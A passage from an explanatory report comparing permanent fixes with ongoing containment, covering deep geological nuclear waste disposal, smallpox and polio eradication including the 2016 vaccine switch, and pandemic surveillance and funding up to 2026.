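1. Workers seal the fuel in a canister with an iron core and a copper shell. The iron resists the pressure underground, and the copper resists corrosion because deep groundwater contains almost no oxygen.
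2. They surround the canister with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. It seals the gaps, cushions the canister against small movements of the rock, and allows water and dissolved material to pass only extremely slowly.
3. The bedrock, which is 1.9 billion years old, keeps the canisters 400 to 450 metres away from weather, ice ages and people. Water moves through it slowly, so any leak would take a long time to reach the surface.

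The aim is to isolate the fuel for at least 100,000 years. None of the barriers needs power, money or staff once the site is closed. Confidence in them depends on predictions that nobody can test over the full period, and scientists have disagreed about the copper. Researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reported that it could corrode even in water without oxygen. In 2018 a Swedish court advised against approving a repository of the same design at Forsmark without more evidence on this point. The government approved it in 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

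Finland's nuclear regulator concluded on 4 August 2026 that Onkalo met the safety requirements. *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000. The government granted the operating licence on 22 October, but Posiva cannot bury any fuel until it finishes its tests and the regulator inspects the plant. Joule Post expects burial to begin in the first half of 2027, but *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Posiva has given no detailed schedule.

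The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva plans to bury up to 60 a year until the 2120s, when it will fill in the remaining tunnels and hand responsibility to the Finnish state. So even this fix requires about another century of careful work. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, named "the stability of the society" as one of the conditions for getting the licence.

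The International Atomic Energy Agency intends to keep applying safeguards to used fuel after a repository closes, mainly by checking that nobody is digging towards it, because the fuel contains plutonium and becomes easier to handle as its most intense radioactivity dies away. This is much less work than replacing thousands of casks, and the barriers would still contain the radiation if the checks stopped.

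### The accident in New Mexico

The United States already has a deep repository for a different kind of waste. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico opened in 1999 and takes tools, clothing, sludge and other material contaminated with plutonium by the nuclear weapons programme. Workers put it in rooms cut into a bed of salt about 650 metres down. Salt flows slowly under pressure, so over the years it closes around the drums.

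On 14 February 2014 one of the drums burst. It came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where workers had mixed nitrate salts with an absorbent. Chemists had recommended a mineral absorbent, but the laboratory's written procedure called for an organic one, and the workers used cat litter made from wheat. Nitrates make organic material burn more easily. The mixture slowly heated up until the drum's lid gave way, releasing plutonium and americium into the tunnels.

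An alarm switched the ventilation to filters, but a little of the material leaked past them and reached the surface. About twenty workers received low doses. Investigators from the US Department of Energy concluded that better control of the waste at Los Alamos would have prevented the accident.

The repository stayed closed for almost three years, until January 2017. In 2016 the *Los Angeles Times* put the direct cost of the clean-up at $640 million and estimated the total could exceed $2 billion, including a new ventilation system and extra years of operation. The Department of Energy also settled with New Mexico for about $74 million. Risk was concentrated because there was no other repository for this waste. A mistake with one drum stopped all disposal, and weapons sites around the country had to keep their drums for longer.

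The accident is weak evidence about whether salt can hold waste for 10,000 years, because it happened while the site was open and safety still depended on people following procedures. Such care can fade, as it had at Minot. Burial had created an opportunity for the accident, but part of the Department of Energy's remedy was to finish the burial by sealing off the rooms that held other suspect drums from Los Alamos.

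### The case for watching the waste

Some opponents of burial favor *rolling stewardship*, in which each generation looks after the waste and trains the next to take over. One of its best-known advocates is Gordon Edwards, a mathematician who leads the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group. He proposes a formal handover about every 20 years, in which the outgoing guardians pass on their records and skills. The waste would stay in strong, accessible containers so that people could inspect it, repair leaks and move it if they found a better method.

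Edwards mainly argues that nobody can prove a repository will work for 100,000 years. If a buried canister leaked, people might not find out until the contamination had spread, and by then they might not know what was buried or how to reach it. Guardians who can see the containers don't need a perfect forecast, because they can correct mistakes as they appear.

Some supporters of nuclear power also favour surface storage, because it is cheap and keeps the fuel available for future reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *Surface storage of used nuclear fuel* defends this approach. In response to Macfarlane's worry about losing control, it argues that the necessary precautions are simple and that later generations will remember them as long as they can still read.

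The obvious objection is that rolling stewardship assumes institutions will last, which is in doubt. Besides being able to read, the guardians need money, trained workers and heavily shielded buildings for moving the fuel, in every century, including during wars and economic collapses. A 2000 report for the US National Academies, which the NRC quotes, warned that any plan made now will probably stop protecting people before the waste stops being dangerous. It recommended regular, thorough reviews of contaminated sites so that they would not be neglected. This supports Edwards's distrust of a single permanent plan, but the reviews would also need a lasting institution to carry them out.

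Waste stored on the surface may stay safe through a short lapse in care. Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site in Ukraine for five weeks in 2022, and its used-fuel store lost outside power for several days. The fuel was old enough for the water in its pool to keep it cool without power, and Ukrainian staff stayed at work for more than three weeks without relief. If everyone had left for good, the outcome would eventually have been much worse. When stewardship fails, the waste is also left on the surface among people who may no longer know how to handle it, whereas material leaking from a buried canister would still have to pass through clay and hundreds of metres of rock.

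Both approaches also raise questions of fairness. Under rolling stewardship, people who never used the electricity have to pay for the waste indefinitely. Burial makes the generations that benefited pay most of the cost, but it limits what their descendants can do if they disagree with the decision.

### Keeping the waste within reach

Many countries have sought a middle course in *retrievability*, burying waste in a way that lets people take it out again. French law requires the country's planned repository to remain reversible for at least 100 years. The American rules for Yucca Mountain required the operator to be able to retrieve the fuel for up to 50 years after burial began. The disposal standard with the 100-year limit on guarding also requires that most of the waste remain removable for a reasonable time after disposal.

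Buried waste can be hard to retrieve when nobody planned for it, as Germany has found. Between 1967 and 1978, workers put about 126,000 containers of radioactive waste into Asse, an old salt mine. Water later began to leak in and the mine became unstable. The authorities decided in 2010 to take the waste out, and have spent more than a decade planning how to do it safely.

Making waste retrievable has costs in safety as well as money, especially if the tunnels stay open:

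- Fresh air brings in oxygen, which corrodes metal, and pumping out water disturbs the natural flow that the safety calculations rely on.
- The rock around an open tunnel loosens with time. In salt, workers have to keep cutting back the walls that would otherwise close around the waste.
- Staff spend more years underground, exposed to fires, rockfalls and accidents like the one in New Mexico.
- Thieves or a hostile government can reach the plutonium more easily.
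- If a war or an economic collapse drives the staff away, they leave an open route between the waste and the surface.

Leaving a repository open gives its staff time to find and correct flaws, but they might abandon it before they can seal it. Suppose the chance of abandonment is 1 in 10,000 each year, or about 1% over a century. If abandonment would do as much harm as an undetected flaw, keeping the site open for that century is worthwhile only if monitoring has more than a 1% chance of revealing a serious flaw in time to correct it.

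Monitoring may well reveal badly made canisters or unexpected water in the first few decades. It is much less likely to detect corrosion that takes thousands of years to matter, so the benefit of waiting to close a tunnel probably shrinks while the danger that it will be abandoned continues. Posiva plans to fill each tunnel with clay soon after placing the canisters. Its successors could still dig them out, with difficulty, but the canisters' safety would not depend on anyone returning to close the tunnel.

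## Smallpox and polio: ending a disease instead of controlling it

Eradicating a disease is the clearest example of a decisive fix. A child born today needs no protection from natural smallpox, whereas buried nuclear waste is still there. *After the honeymoon, the divorce* notes that the only other disease to have been eradicated is rinderpest, which affected cattle. The campaign against polio has come very close, but it has been running since 1988, and one of its attempts to complete eradication paralysed more children than it was meant to save.

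### How many people need the vaccine

An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other person on average. Epidemiologists write R₀ for the number that one case would infect if nobody was immune. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects R₀ × (1 − v) others. The disease dies out when that number is below one, which happens when

v > 1 − 1/R₀

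Estimates of R₀ for smallpox mostly fall between 3.5 and 6. If it is 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Measles spreads much more easily, and if its R₀ is 15, the threshold is 93%. These figures are the share of people who must be immune. If a vaccine protects 95% of those who receive it, health workers have to vaccinate 84% of the population to make 80% immune.

A country can stop a disease without vaccinating everyone, but the disease can still spread in a district where too few people are immune, even if the national average is high. If 90% of a country is immune but only 50% of one district is, each smallpox case in that district would still infect 2.5 others on average.

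### The economics of finishing

The economist Scott Barrett has compared eradicating a disease with controlling it permanently. Control costs money every year for as long as the disease exists. Eradication costs more at the start, but if countries can then stop vaccinating, they save that yearly cost for ever. At an interest rate of 3%, saving $100 million a year for ever is worth about $3.3 billion today.

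*Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Michael Hoel, 2007) finds that where eradication is possible, the best policy is either to eradicate or to vaccinate at a low rate, and never to vaccinate at a high rate permanently. The threshold helps explain why. Keeping smallpox very rare would mean holding immunity close to 80% for ever, while pushing it slightly above 80% everywhere would eventually allow vaccination to stop.

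The main campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979, and the countries that had the disease paid roughly two-thirds of it. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus Control*, used an estimate that the world saved about $1.4 billion a year afterwards, and calculated that the benefits were worth 159 times the cost.

Countries get those savings only if every country eliminates the disease. Suppose that 50 countries would each save $20 million a year once a disease was gone. The last infected country would save only $1 million a year and would have to spend $100 million to eliminate it. Its future savings are worth about $33 million today, so it has little reason to act. The other countries' savings are worth $33 billion, so they would gain by paying the full $100 million if they could agree on how to share it. Even for smallpox, WHO had trouble raising the roughly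 $100 million that came from abroad.

Money is not always enough to eradicate a disease. In 2003 the Nigerian state of Kano suspended polio vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine made girls infertile. The boycott lasted less than a year, but it set back the worldwide campaign because the virus spread from northern Nigeria and reinfected about 20 countries.

### How smallpox ended

In 1967, when WHO intensified its campaign, smallpox was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million. The original plan relied heavily on vaccinating at least 80% of the people in every affected country. In crowded parts of South Asia, the disease kept spreading even where teams had met that target.

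William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, had found a better method in December 1966, when an outbreak began and he had too little vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, and sent his teams to vaccinate people around each patient and in places where the virus was likely to spread next. Smallpox disappeared from the region within months, although fewer than half the people there had received the vaccine.

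This approach, *surveillance and ring vaccination*, could succeed below the 80% threshold because the threshold assumes immunity is scattered at random, whereas Foege's teams vaccinated people where the virus was spreading. The method needs very good information about where cases are, and in India health workers eventually searched about 100 million homes in a single round.

The characteristics of smallpox and its vaccine made eradication possible. Cases were easy to recognise, and people rarely passed the virus on before they were visibly ill. Illness usually began about two weeks after infection, and vaccination up to three or four days after exposure could still prevent it. A single dose left a scar, so workers could see who had been vaccinated. The freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat.

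The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, after a two-year search found no more cases. Maalin later worked for the polio campaign in Somalia and died of malaria in 2013 while helping to fight a new polio outbreak.

### What the fix left behind

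Smallpox killed again less than a year after Maalin's illness. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught it in a building where scientists were studying the virus. She died on 11 September. Her mother also caught it but survived. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a ventilation duct. A court later rejected the case against the university, and nobody has established how Parker caught the disease.

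Her death encouraged laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. By the mid-1980s only two official stocks remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia later moved the Moscow stock to a laboratory in Siberia. WHO's member states agreed in 1996 to destroy both stocks in June 1999, then postponed the date to 2002, and have since allowed research to continue without a fixed deadline.

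People who want to destroy the stocks argue that an accident or theft could restart the disease, and that scientists already have the virus's genetic sequence. The United States and Russia reply that researchers need live virus to test drugs and vaccines in case smallpox returns from somewhere else. That worry has some basis, since in 2014 a worker clearing a storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, at least two of which contained live virus. Biotechnology has also made it much cheaper to create related viruses, so destroying the official stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone.

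The Soviet Union proposed the eradication campaign in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine, but its military was also developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that Soviet planners saw the end of vaccination as an opportunity, because the weapon would do more damage to people without immunity. He described a stockpile of about 20 tonnes. Outside experts have not been able to confirm that amount, although there is other evidence that the programme existed.

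Lost immunity has also helped mpox, a milder relative of smallpox that spreads from animals and between people. Smallpox vaccine protects substantially against it. Anne Rimoin and colleagues (2010) found that mpox was about 20 times as common in part of the Democratic Republic of Congo as in the 1980s, and that vaccinated people had about a fifth of the risk of unvaccinated people. A worldwide outbreak that began in 2022 has infected more than 100,000 people.

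These dangers are serious but much smaller than the danger smallpox posed. Even if there were a 1% chance every year of a release that killed 10 million people, the average toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, a twentieth of the toll in 1967. But the deaths would be concentrated in rare outbreaks, which could be large because most people alive today have never had the vaccine. Several governments therefore keep emergency supplies of it, so a small form of containment continues even though the disease has been eradicated.

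### Why polio is harder

Like smallpox, polio has no animal host, but it is much harder to find because most infected people never know they have it. The virus multiplies in the gut and spreads mainly through faeces. Wild poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one does not protect against the others.

| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cases | Nearly every infection causes a rash | About 1 infection in 200 causes paralysis for type 1, and 1 in 2,000 for type 2 |
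| Spread by people without symptoms | Very rare | Common |
| Doses needed | Usually one | Several |
| Sign of vaccination | A scar | No lasting mark |
| Outbreaks caused by the vaccine's own virus | None of any size | Hundreds of paralysed children a year |

By the time a type 2 polio outbreak paralyses one child, it has probably infected about 2,000 people, so vaccinating around a visible case usually comes too late. The oral vaccine also works less well where children have many other gut infections. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, Nicholas Grassly and colleagues (2006) estimated that each dose of the standard vaccine protected only 9% of children against type 1. At that rate, making 80% of children immune would take about 17 doses each. India still ended wild polio in 2011, using improved vaccines and repeated campaigns that reached almost every child.

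The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, UNICEF and Rotary International, has cut polio cases by more than 99.9% since 1988. Wild poliovirus types 2 and 3 have been eradicated, and wild type 1 survives only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

### The 2016 switch

Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened polioviruses. Vaccinated children shed these viruses, which can immunise other children nearby. The weakened virus soon runs out of people to infect if most children are immune, but if few are, it can circulate for months and mutate until it spreads and causes paralysis like wild polio. Very rarely, the weakened virus can also regain its strength in the vaccinated child and cause paralysis within weeks.

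By 2016 the vaccine's type 2 component seemed to be doing more harm than good. Nobody had detected wild type 2 since 1999, but the component caused over 90% of the outbreak cases from vaccine viruses, according to GPEI's *OPV Cessation*. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories withdrew it within two weeks and switched to a vaccine containing only types 1 and 3. To reduce the danger, many of them added an injected vaccine made from killed virus. This vaccine protects children from paralysis and cannot cause polio, but it does much less to stop the virus from spreading through the gut, and supplies of it ran short.

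The planners expected a few type 2 outbreaks, which health workers would have to stop before immunity faded. Early results looked good, and WHO's Roland Sutter wrote an article titled *Study shows “the switch” was a success*. Sutter later joined Natalia Molodecky in an independent evaluation that GPEI commissioned, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (2024), which concluded that "the switch was a failure".

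In the eight years after the switch, type 2 vaccine viruses spread in 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children. GPEI spent more than $1.8 billion responding to the outbreaks. Between January 2010 and April 2016, the same kind of virus had paralysed 318 children. The number paralysed each year rose about eightfold, from 50 to over 400. The evaluation reports a tenfold increase because it compares totals from periods of different lengths.

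The comparison also leaves out the children whom the old vaccine itself would have paralysed. It had been paralysing 200 to 400 recipients or their contacts a year, and GPEI attributes up to 38% of such cases to type 2. Withdrawing type 2 may therefore have spared as many as 150 children a year, or 1,200 over the eight years. Even after subtracting these children and the roughly 400 whom outbreaks would have paralysed at the earlier rate, the switch appears to have left at least 1,700 more children paralysed.

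Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame GPEI's failure to stop outbreaks early. Pakistan and Syria ended theirs quickly with large vaccination campaigns, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo did not. To fight a type 2 outbreak, health workers had to use the type 2 oral vaccine again, which ended the outbreak if they reached enough children but could start another if they reached too few. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, scientists identified 26 separate type 2 strains that had become virulent again, and 22 of them came from vaccine used inside the country after the switch.

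Cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth, when 42% of detections came from places that recent vaccination campaigns in the same country had missed. Nigeria was also less able to respond because it had cut back preventive campaigns after ending wild polio. Protection often decays like this under containment, but here it decayed during an attempted fix.

GPEI accepts that it made mistakes before and after the switch. It says immunity in some places was lower than it had estimated, and points out that type 2 cases fell by about 60% between 2020 and 2023. Since 2021 it has used a new type 2 vaccine that is much less likely to regain the ability to cause paralysis, though outbreaks have continued to arise.

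The switch was hard to reverse. Every month without type 2 vaccine produced more children who could catch and spread the virus, so bringing the vaccine back became riskier. GPEI will face the same problem when it withdraws the other two types. A failure then could be worse, because type 1 paralyses about ten times as many of the people it infects as type 2 does. Molodecky and Sutter advise waiting until wild polio is gone and GPEI has shown that it can end outbreaks within six months. They also suggest withdrawing the vaccine one region at a time and deciding beforehand what would count as failure.

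### Polio in 2026

GPEI originally aimed to eradicate polio by 2000. Its target dates are now 2027 for wild polio and 2029 for vaccine-derived strains, according to Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap*. The table combines case counts from WHO (2026) with later reports from the two countries where wild polio survives.

| Year | Wild polio cases | Type 2 vaccine-derived cases |
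|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 396 |
| 2024 | 99 | 448 |
| 2025 | 52 | 227 |
| 2026 | At least 53 | 65 by late July |

Wild polio came close to zero in 2021, with six cases. Pakistan has since reduced its cases from 74 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026) gives a count of 11 by the end of November 2026. But Afghanistan had 42 by late October, twice its total for 2025. Officials there blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). WHO also points to restrictions on house-to-house vaccination in the south, according to KabulNow's *Polio Continues to Spread in Afghanistan, Southern Provinces Hardest Hit, WHO Warns* (2026). The 2027 target now looks out of reach, since GPEI needs a long period without finding the virus before it can declare success.

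Five African countries have stopped their outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Five African countries end polio outbreaks* (2026). However, GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) records 20 cases of vaccine-derived type 1 polio in South Sudan this year.

Funding has fallen while this work continues. GPEI's budget dropped from $1.1 billion in 2025 to $786 million in 2026, according to Devex, and in October 2025 GPEI (2025) reported a $1.7 billion funding gap in its 2022 to 2029 plan. Britain has since decided to end its direct funding. Levin (2026), in *World Polio Day*, reports doctors' warnings that this could weaken the whole effort. Adepoju (2026), in *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built*, writes that with less money, countries have to choose which laboratories, surveillance networks and local health workers to keep.

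Spending on polio would continue for years after eradication. Countries would have to keep vaccinating, keep looking for the virus and guard the samples in laboratories and vaccine factories. GPEI's *Sustaining a Polio-free World* (2026) estimates that this would cost $6.9 billion to $8.7 billion over the ten years after countries stop using oral vaccine. That is $690 million to $870 million a year, about the same as GPEI's budget for 2026. For at least a decade, then, far fewer children would be paralysed, but the world would see little of the saving in Barrett's model.

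### Finish the job or settle for control

Some veterans of the smallpox campaign have argued for giving up on eradicating polio. Isao Arita, who led WHO's smallpox programme in its final years, proposed with Miyuki Nakane and Frank Fenner in 2006 that countries should aim to keep polio below 500 cases a year and then rely on routine vaccination. They doubted that the world could reach zero cases in countries with war, weak governments and fast-growing populations, and twenty years later polio survives in countries like these.

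The cost of the last cases is another argument for control. GPEI's 2025 budget works out at nearly $4 million for each child paralysed by wild or type 2 vaccine-derived polio that year. The same money could prevent many more deaths from measles or malaria. This figure is a little unfair, because it ignores the children who would have caught polio without the campaign. Eradication may also be unfair to poor countries, which do most of the work and may have more urgent problems. The public health specialist Teshome Gebre made this case in 2021, mainly about Guinea worm, a parasite also targeted for eradication. He wanted affected countries to lead such decisions and thought that eradication campaigns weakened their health systems. Hopkins, Ijaz and colleagues (2021) answered in *Reply to Rethinking disease eradication* that these campaigns also strengthen health systems.

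Supporters of eradication reply that control would not stay cheap or effective. Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens (2007) estimated that relying on routine vaccination alone could eventually leave about 200,000 children a year paralysed in poor countries. They also described how falling cases can lead governments to cut spending, which lets the disease return. In an opinion article in Khaleej Times, a health economist put the savings from eradication at more than $33 billion this century, compared with continuing to control outbreaks. That estimate assumed GPEI would meet the schedule it had then, which it has not.

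The disagreement depends heavily on whether the last countries with polio can eliminate it. Razia Pendse, a senior WHO official, told the World Health Assembly in May 2026 that the remaining gaps were "gaps in political will" and not scientific ones, according to GPEI's *Closing the final gaps* (2026). Political will could get vaccinators into more Afghan homes, but part of the problem is technical. The vaccine that best stops polio from spreading can also start outbreaks. Molodecky and Sutter call for research into one that could stop the spread without causing outbreaks.

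Permanent control has the same difficulty. Countries that keep using oral vaccine will keep causing some outbreaks. In countries that rely on the injected vaccine, the virus can spread unseen and paralyse children who have missed their injections. Control would therefore work best in countries with strong routine vaccination, most of which have already got rid of polio. Where polio persists, health workers would still have to find and vaccinate the children they are missing now, probably with less money from abroad.

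## Pandemic surveillance and the hunt for the next virus

The smallpox and polio campaigns targeted known diseases, but the next pandemic may come from an unknown virus. Health workers therefore have to watch for anything unusual and stop outbreaks while they are small. This work has to continue indefinitely, because viruses keep passing from animals to people. Some scientists have proposed finding dangerous viruses in animals before they infect anyone.

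### How an outbreak comes to light

Most warnings begin when a doctor or nurse reports a sick patient. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, describe three reporting channels in Thailand. Hospitals report cases of listed diseases, local officials report unusual events, and laboratories report test results. Staff must report the 13 most dangerous diseases, such as Ebola and plague, within three hours and investigate within 12.

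Wastewater testing can detect infections in people who never see a doctor and so don't appear in these reports. Infected people shed many kinds of virus in their faeces, so a sample from a treatment works can reveal a virus before any hospital notices it. In 2022 British laboratories found poliovirus in London's sewage although nobody in the city had been paralysed. The tests cannot show who is infected, and they miss places without sewers.

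Most tests are also designed to detect one particular virus. Genetic sequencing can identify a virus that nobody was looking for, and scientists can compare samples from different patients to estimate when an outbreak began.

Governments must report serious outbreaks to WHO under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. The current version dates from 2005, two years after China's secrecy helped a new disease, SARS, to spread abroad. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 hours to notify WHO if the event could become an international emergency. It asks four questions:

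- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is it likely to spread to other countries?
- Is it likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

Two yeses are enough to require notification. A few diseases, including smallpox and any new type of human influenza, always require it.

WHO can ask a government about rumours of an outbreak, but it cannot send investigators without permission or punish a government that stays silent. Governments also have a reason to delay reporting. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days.

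### The 7-1-7 target

Delay matters because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If cases double every two weeks, an outbreak grows 64-fold in 12 weeks.

In 2021 Tom Frieden, who leads the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, and his colleagues proposed that health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the authorities within one more day, and complete the first response within another seven. The response consists of up to seven actions, including sending a team, confirming the cause in a laboratory and treating patients safely. WHO and the World Bank have adopted these targets, according to Global Health NOW (2026).

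In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) applied the target to past outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Thailand later applied it nationwide.

| | Five countries, 2018–2022 | Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Events assessed | 41 | 1,435 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
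| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Responded within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| Met all three targets | 27% | 50% |

The gap between the two columns is hard to interpret because officials in the five countries picked serious events with good records, whereas Thailand counted every event that met its national criteria. Neither study could include outbreaks that nobody detected, so both probably make surveillance look better than it is.

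In the five countries, the most common reason for late detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Responses were often late because money and supplies did not arrive quickly. Countries were surprisingly slow to deal with familiar diseases. None of the ten outbreaks of diseases with a vaccine, such as measles, met all three targets, while six of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, did. One of those ten went undetected for 157 days. The gap was smaller in a larger set of outbreaks in the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights*, where 23% of outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases met all three targets, compared with 40% of others.

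Some of these delays would be cheap to fix. Aid workers in one Thai camp had been reporting diarrhoea cases through the wrong channel, and officials changed the procedure after the review revealed the mistake. Fixing other delays requires steady funding. South Sudan has introduced the target in only four of its ten states because it lacks money, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026).

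### Ebola in 2026

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo shows how testing for the wrong virus can delay detection. Officials declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026, but sequencing later indicated that it had begun in February, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. Early tests were for the more common Ebola virus, but this outbreak came from the rare Bundibugyo virus, which has no approved vaccine or treatment.

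By August, 60% to 70% of new patients had not been monitored as contacts of earlier cases. WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November.

The virus also reached Uganda, which controlled it quickly. When WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reviewed the epidemic in late August, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. The virus was the same in both countries, so the difference in outcome must come mostly from the conditions and the response. In eastern Congo, health workers faced rebel threats and long unpaved roads, and some went on strike because nobody had paid them.

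### Panic and neglect

Governments tend to spend heavily on preparedness after a pandemic and then lose interest, a pattern that the World Bank and others call the *cycle of panic and neglect*. The neglect is understandable because, if the chance of a major pandemic is 2% a year, a politician who serves a four-year term has a 92% chance of leaving office before one happens. Over 50 years, however, the chance of at least one is 64%.

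The United States entered the Covid-19 pandemic in a phase of public health neglect. A 2020 investigation by Kaiser Health News and the Associated Press found that state and local health departments had lost at least 38,000 jobs since the 2008 recession. WHO's base budget, which excludes most emergency appeals, rose after the pandemic began and has since fallen.

| Two-year period | WHO base budget |
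|---|---|
| 2020–21, approved before Covid-19 | $3.8 billion |
| 2024–25 | $5.0 billion |
| 2026–27, first proposal | $5.3 billion |
| 2026–27, approved | $4.2 billion |

The approved budget is still larger than the pre-pandemic one, but prices have risen a great deal since then. Devex's *What you need to know about WHO's 2026-2027 budget proposal* puts the budget's value at about $3.2 billion when adjusted for inflation.

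Much of the cut follows from the loss of WHO's largest donor, the United States, which completed its withdrawal in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *WHO to Cut Jobs Amid ‘Significant’ Funding Constraints* (2026). Argentina has also decided to leave. *WHO Cutting Up to 25% of Staff by June 2026* (Fletcher, 2025) estimated that WHO would lose 2,371 of its 9,457 staff by mid-2026. The base budget for its African region, which includes Congo, fell from $1.33 billion to $1.14 billion, according to WHO's *Programme Budget 2026–2027* (2025). National delegates warned that the staff cuts were weakening WHO's ability to respond to emergencies, according to Health Policy Watch, but nobody has shown that the cuts delayed the discovery of the Ebola outbreak.

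The United States has also cut its own programmes. By late summer 2025 the White House had no senior official for pandemic preparedness, according to Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. The Global Health Technologies Coalition's *Innovation interrupted* (2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health ended a research network that tracked high-risk viruses in Africa and Southeast Asia.

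Even the organisations that warn about neglect are closing. IPPS (2026), a secretariat that tracks progress towards faster vaccines, tests and treatments, lists both itself and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board as ending in 2026–27. The board's last warning, *A World on the Edge* (2026), came in May and finds that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging. Faster detection may have kept some of them small, according to The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026), but the board thinks preparedness is falling behind the risk.

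### New rules and an unfinished agreement

While budgets fell, governments strengthened the International Health Regulations with amendments that took effect in September 2025. The amendments let WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than it could declare before, and require each country to name an authority to carry out the regulations. The United States rejected the amendments, so it is not bound by them.

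WHO's member states also adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but no country can join it yet. Governments must first finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and then 60 of them must ratify the agreement.

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries have good reason to want these terms in writing. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

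Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In September they were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network.

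### Looking for viruses in animals

Surveillance of this kind starts only once people are ill. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) tried to start earlier with PREDICT, a programme that looked for unknown viruses in animals and trained people to prevent outbreaks. According to Makowski's *Zoonotic Disease Research Program Shut Down*, it began after an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu and ran for ten years. PREDICT cost about $200 million and found more than 900 new viruses. Its main funding ended in 2019, a few months before the world learned of Covid-19.

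In 2018 Dennis Carroll, who had designed PREDICT, and several colleagues proposed a far larger search, the Global Virome Project. They estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.67 million undiscovered viruses from the families that matter most, and that between 631,000 and 827,000 of them might be able to infect people. Finding most of these undiscovered viruses would take ten years and cost about $1.2 billion, a small sum compared with the trillions of dollars that Covid-19 cost.

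Supporters hoped that such a catalogue would let scientists develop tests, drugs and vaccines in advance. It could also show which animals and places carry the most risk, so that people could change how they farm, hunt or trade there. The search would also leave trained staff and laboratories that could detect human outbreaks. Myers (2023) argued more broadly for keeping surveillance programmes funded in *Funding for Key Public Health Surveillance Programs Must Continue*, but acknowledged that virus hunting was the most controversial of them.

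In 2018, the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen doubted that cataloguing animal viruses would do much to predict pandemics. Very few animal viruses cause a pandemic, and scientists cannot reliably identify those few from their genomes. The three wanted to spend the money on monitoring people who live and work close to animals. The 2026 Ebola outbreak supports their view. Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus behind it since 2007, but there was still no approved vaccine, and the first tests missed the virus.

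### Esvelt's objection

USAID launched PREDICT's successor, DEEP VZN, in October 2021 with a planned budget of $125 million. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the program's best-known critics, told a US Senate subcommittee in August 2022 that identifying viruses able to cause pandemics could do far more harm than good.

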